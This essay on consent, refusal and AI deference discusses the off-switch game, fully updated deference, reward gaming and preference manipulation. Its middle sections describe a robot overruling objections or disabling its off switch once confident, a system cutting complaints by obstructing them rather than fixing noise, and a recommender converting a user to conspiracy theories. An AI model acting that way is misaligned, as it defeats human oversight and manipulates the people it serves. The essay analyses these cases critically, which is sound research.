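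A patient's refusal is binding only if he is competent, so a surgeon could get around it by deciding that anyone who refuses must be confused. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. A similar rule for towns would stop a developer from using residents' refusal as proof that they misunderstood the question.

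### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a robot whose only goal is to help a person would let that person stop it. The robot has a plan but doesn't know what the plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for her to let it continue or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

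Suppose the plan is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.5 if she always judges correctly, because the plan goes ahead only when it is good. Her decision gives the robot information about whether the plan is good. A lightning strike that cut the power would give it no such information, because lightning is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one.

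People also make mistakes. If p is the robot's confidence that the plan is good, and e is the chance that people judge it wrongly, then

acting at once = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

waiting = p × (1 − e) − (1 − p) × e = p − e

If the robot is 90% confident in its plan (p = 0.9) and people are wrong 20% of the time (e = 0.2), acting is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth 0.7, so the robot acts. It prefers waiting only when p is below 1 − e, that is, when its confidence in the plan is lower than the probability that people are right.

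The robot can take an objection into account and still overrule it. Suppose it is 90% confident in its plan and hears a "no" from people who are wrong 20% of the time. Bayes' rule would lower its confidence to 69%. The plan's expected value would still be about 0.38, so the robot would go ahead. A second, independent "no" would lower its confidence to 36%, and it would stop. If the robot had treated the first "no" as a decision, it would have stopped then.

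Whoever estimates e therefore has a lot of influence over whether the robot defers. Suppose a developer believes that people never approve a bad plan but refuse 40% of good ones because of status quo bias. The developer's robot would stop deferring at about 71% confidence, compared with 80% in the example above.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a system should always defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose useful plans.

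If human error follows the model of noisy choice with β = 1, people misjudge a plan worth +1 or −1 about 27% of the time, but one worth +5 or −5 less than 1% of the time. A robot that assumed this would defer more on important decisions. That is reassuring if the assumption is true, but people may be especially likely to misjudge important decisions they have never faced before.

### Deference that runs out

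A robot that keeps learning about people may eventually become 99% confident in a plan. If people are wrong 20% of the time, acting is worth 0.98 and deferring to them is worth 0.79. Critics of this approach call this the problem of fully updated deference. A system that defers only because people's choices are evidence will stop deferring once it thinks it has enough.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Russell's research centre and Yudkowsky's organisation over this problem. In the essay's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer but no reason to let them stop the plan.

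Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disable its off switch even before it is confident in its plan, if it had another way to learn what people want. At 50% confidence, waiting for people who are wrong 20% of the time is worth 0.30. If studying them instead reduced the payoff by 0.1 but revealed for certain whether the plan was good, that would be worth 0.40. The robot would do better to disable the switch, study people, and decide for itself.

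Defenders of the approach can reply that a system that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by acting on it, and that the real problem is a system that learns the wrong thing. This is a fair reply, but it is hard to check whether a system has learned correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that its conclusions depend on assumptions that behaviour can't test. A system with a wrong assumption could become more confident every year and attribute each new protest to bias. It would then no longer have a reason to respect the off switch when people needed it most.

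Supporters of the authority view also reply that a surgeon who operates on a patient against his will wrongs him even if she saves his life. They would want developers to make refusal a constraint, so that the system stops when someone refuses, however confident it is. Developers would then have to define who can refuse and what a refusal covers.

### Reducing the number of objections

A company might try to respect objections by rewarding its AI system for reducing them. The system could remove the causes of the objections, but it could also change people's minds or make it harder to object.

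A data-centre operator with 100 complaints might give its system one point for each complaint that disappears and deduct points for the cost of the method. Quieter fans would remove 30 complaints, with a deduction of 20 points. Advertising would remove 40, with a deduction of 15. Requiring people to create an account before complaining would remove 60, with a deduction of 1. The system would choose the account requirement, which scores 59 and leaves the fans as loud as before.

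*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising researchers. In many of them, a system met the wording of its goal but defeated the purpose. The paper illustrates this with a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things under tables. The collection includes only surprising cases, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. But it gives the operator a good reason to measure the noise as well as the complaints.

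### Changing what people want

Advertising raises a harder problem, because people who change their minds may sincerely stop objecting. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied systems that can influence the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. In one example, Bob doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it would turn him into a believer, and he would rate each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings at the time, three conspiracy theories are worth

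−100 + 100 + 100 = +100

so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this if he started as a sceptic. But if he started as a believer, the system would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Asking him again every year might not help either, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

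Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences should count. They found that each rule either risked influence that people would not want or was too cautious. One of the cautious rules lets the system act only if every version of Bob would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing, so in this example the system cannot act.

The same numbers could describe a student who hates her first piano lesson and loves the later ones. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable, so the mathematics can't distinguish teaching from manipulation. It also can't show whether residents who came to like a data centre had learned something about it or only got used to it.

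Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want, and propose five limits on how they do it:

- A system should not create too much conflict between people's immediate wants and their longer-term values.
- People should still approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should not change their preferences too much or too quickly.
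- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The second limit alone would not protect Bob, because he would look back on his conversion with approval. His protection therefore depends largely on the third limit, which Kanwal and Tran express partly as an influence budget. In each period, designers would estimate how far people's preferences are from what they would have been without the influence. The sum of these gaps would have to stay within the budget.

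If a campaign permanently raised support for a data centre by 2 percentage points, it would use up a budget of 20 points in ten years. It may be sensible to count lasting influence more heavily, but over a long enough period even a good teacher would exceed the budget. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by allowing different comparisons, such as between an AI tutor's influence and a human tutor's. They leave open how large the budget should be and how to measure the gaps.

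Measuring what people want is difficult because asking them can change their answers. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, though the probabilities were the same.

### Exaggerating objections

People also have an incentive to exaggerate once someone starts counting their objections. If a council asks residents to rate a project's harm from 0 to 10 and rejects any project with an average above 5, a resident who thinks the harm is a 4 has a reason to say 8. If the council halved every rating to correct for this, a resident who honestly said 8 would also count as a 4, so honest residents would learn to exaggerate too.

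Quadratic voting is one way to discourage people from exaggerating their objections. Each person receives a fixed number of credits, and casting n votes on an issue requires n² credits. A resident with 100 credits could cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 votes on each of four. But a resident with one serious objection gets the same 100 credits as a resident with several minor ones. Giving people a veto doesn't solve the problem of exaggeration either, because they can still overstate the compensation they need.

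AI makes some kinds of objection easier to produce. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes campaigners using AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. If AI can write thousands of letters to a council at almost no cost, the number of letters is weak evidence of how many people object. A secret ballot of registered voters is harder to inflate, which is a practical reason to let people decide by vote, although campaigners can still use AI to influence voters.

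### When a refusal binds other people

One weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a patient refuses treatment only for himself, while a town that votes "no" also refuses on behalf of the residents who voted "yes". Suppose 50 deaf people in a town of 1,000 need AI-generated captions to follow council meetings. The other 950 could vote to ban the captions and lose nothing themselves. A court could protect the deaf residents' rights, but then the vote would no longer be final.

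Requiring everyone's consent would protect people from being outvoted, but it would block almost every plan. If each person has an independent 1% chance of refusing a good plan, 100 people will all accept it only 37% of the time, and 1,000 people will all accept it about once in 23,000 attempts. Like Yudkowsky's rule, a veto favours people who like things as they are.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. Suppose a town of 1,000 adults supports a data centre by 600 to 400, but the 4,000 adults around it, who would share the cost of the power lines, oppose it by 3,000 to 1,000. A vote of the town alone would approve the data centre, but a vote of the whole region would reject it by 3,400 to 1,600, and neither vote would include future residents. Another vote can't settle which group should decide, because people would first have to agree on who could take part in it.

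These objections are much weaker when people refuse something only for themselves. A resident who doesn't want an AI system to decide her housing application is in a similar position to the patient. European Union data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. To stop the council from using AI for anyone's application, she would need a further argument.

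### Making public consent a condition

Some campaigners want public consent to be a condition for developing the most powerful AI. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* supports a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people have signed it, and Fortune (2025) reported that they included the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the retired admiral Mike Mullen.

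Russell also signed the statement, and Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that he described it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". His description covers the first condition but not the second, which would keep the prohibition in place until the public wanted superintelligence, even if it were safe. This second condition is close to the authority view.

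The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said it should never be developed and 34% chose the safety condition. If the 30% kept that view, support for development could not exceed 70%, even after scientists had shown the technology was safe.

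Other American polls found that majorities had concerns about superintelligence. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand for public buy-in, cites a poll of 1,004 likely voters in which 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it was proven safe. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters in another poll opposed companies building superintelligence.

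None of these polls establishes what would count as "strong public buy-in". Governments would have to choose an electorate, a question and a threshold, and Americans could not consent for everyone else. Governments would also have to define superintelligence. The statement's introduction refers to AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the wording in the launch announcement is "most". Several countries would have to enforce the prohibition, because companies could otherwise move their work elsewhere.

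The public might not want to make the decision directly. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the path of advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second. People can consent through institutions they trust, but they would need a way to withdraw that consent.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. If it had 1,000 members chosen at random from the world's roughly 8 billion people, a country of 8 million would have one member on average. Random selection would avoid relying on people who volunteer to protest, although some of those invited would refuse. An assembly independent of governments would have no obvious way to make companies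 obey it, so it would probably need a treaty that gave its decisions legal force.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supports democratic control of AI in principle. Lovely (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* on "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely replies that nobody voted for companies to build AI that replaces people, and predicts that nobody would if given the chance. Bolt (2026) reports in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* that Amodei has admitted that "no one" elected him. To act on his principle, a company would have to accept in advance that a vote could stop it.

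### Asking again

A community could also consent for a limited time. For example, a town could approve an AI system for handling permits for two years, then vote again. Residents could use what they had learned and would not be bound forever by a decision they made before seeing the system. This arrangement would work best if an independent body ran the vote, kept the ballot wording the same, included people who don't use AI, and offered the option of ending the system.

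The town would still face Bob's problem, because using the system might change what residents want. A state could test for this by choosing at random which towns get the system first. If 60% of residents approved of it in those towns and 45% in the others, living with the system would probably have caused most of the 15-point difference. Researchers would then need to ask residents what they had learned, and check whether it was true, to see how much of the change came from better information.

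The town would also have to be able to act on a refusal. If it had dismissed all the officials who handled permits, residents might vote to keep a system they disliked because nobody else could do the work. Keeping some officials would reduce the savings from AI, but it would give residents a real chance to refuse.
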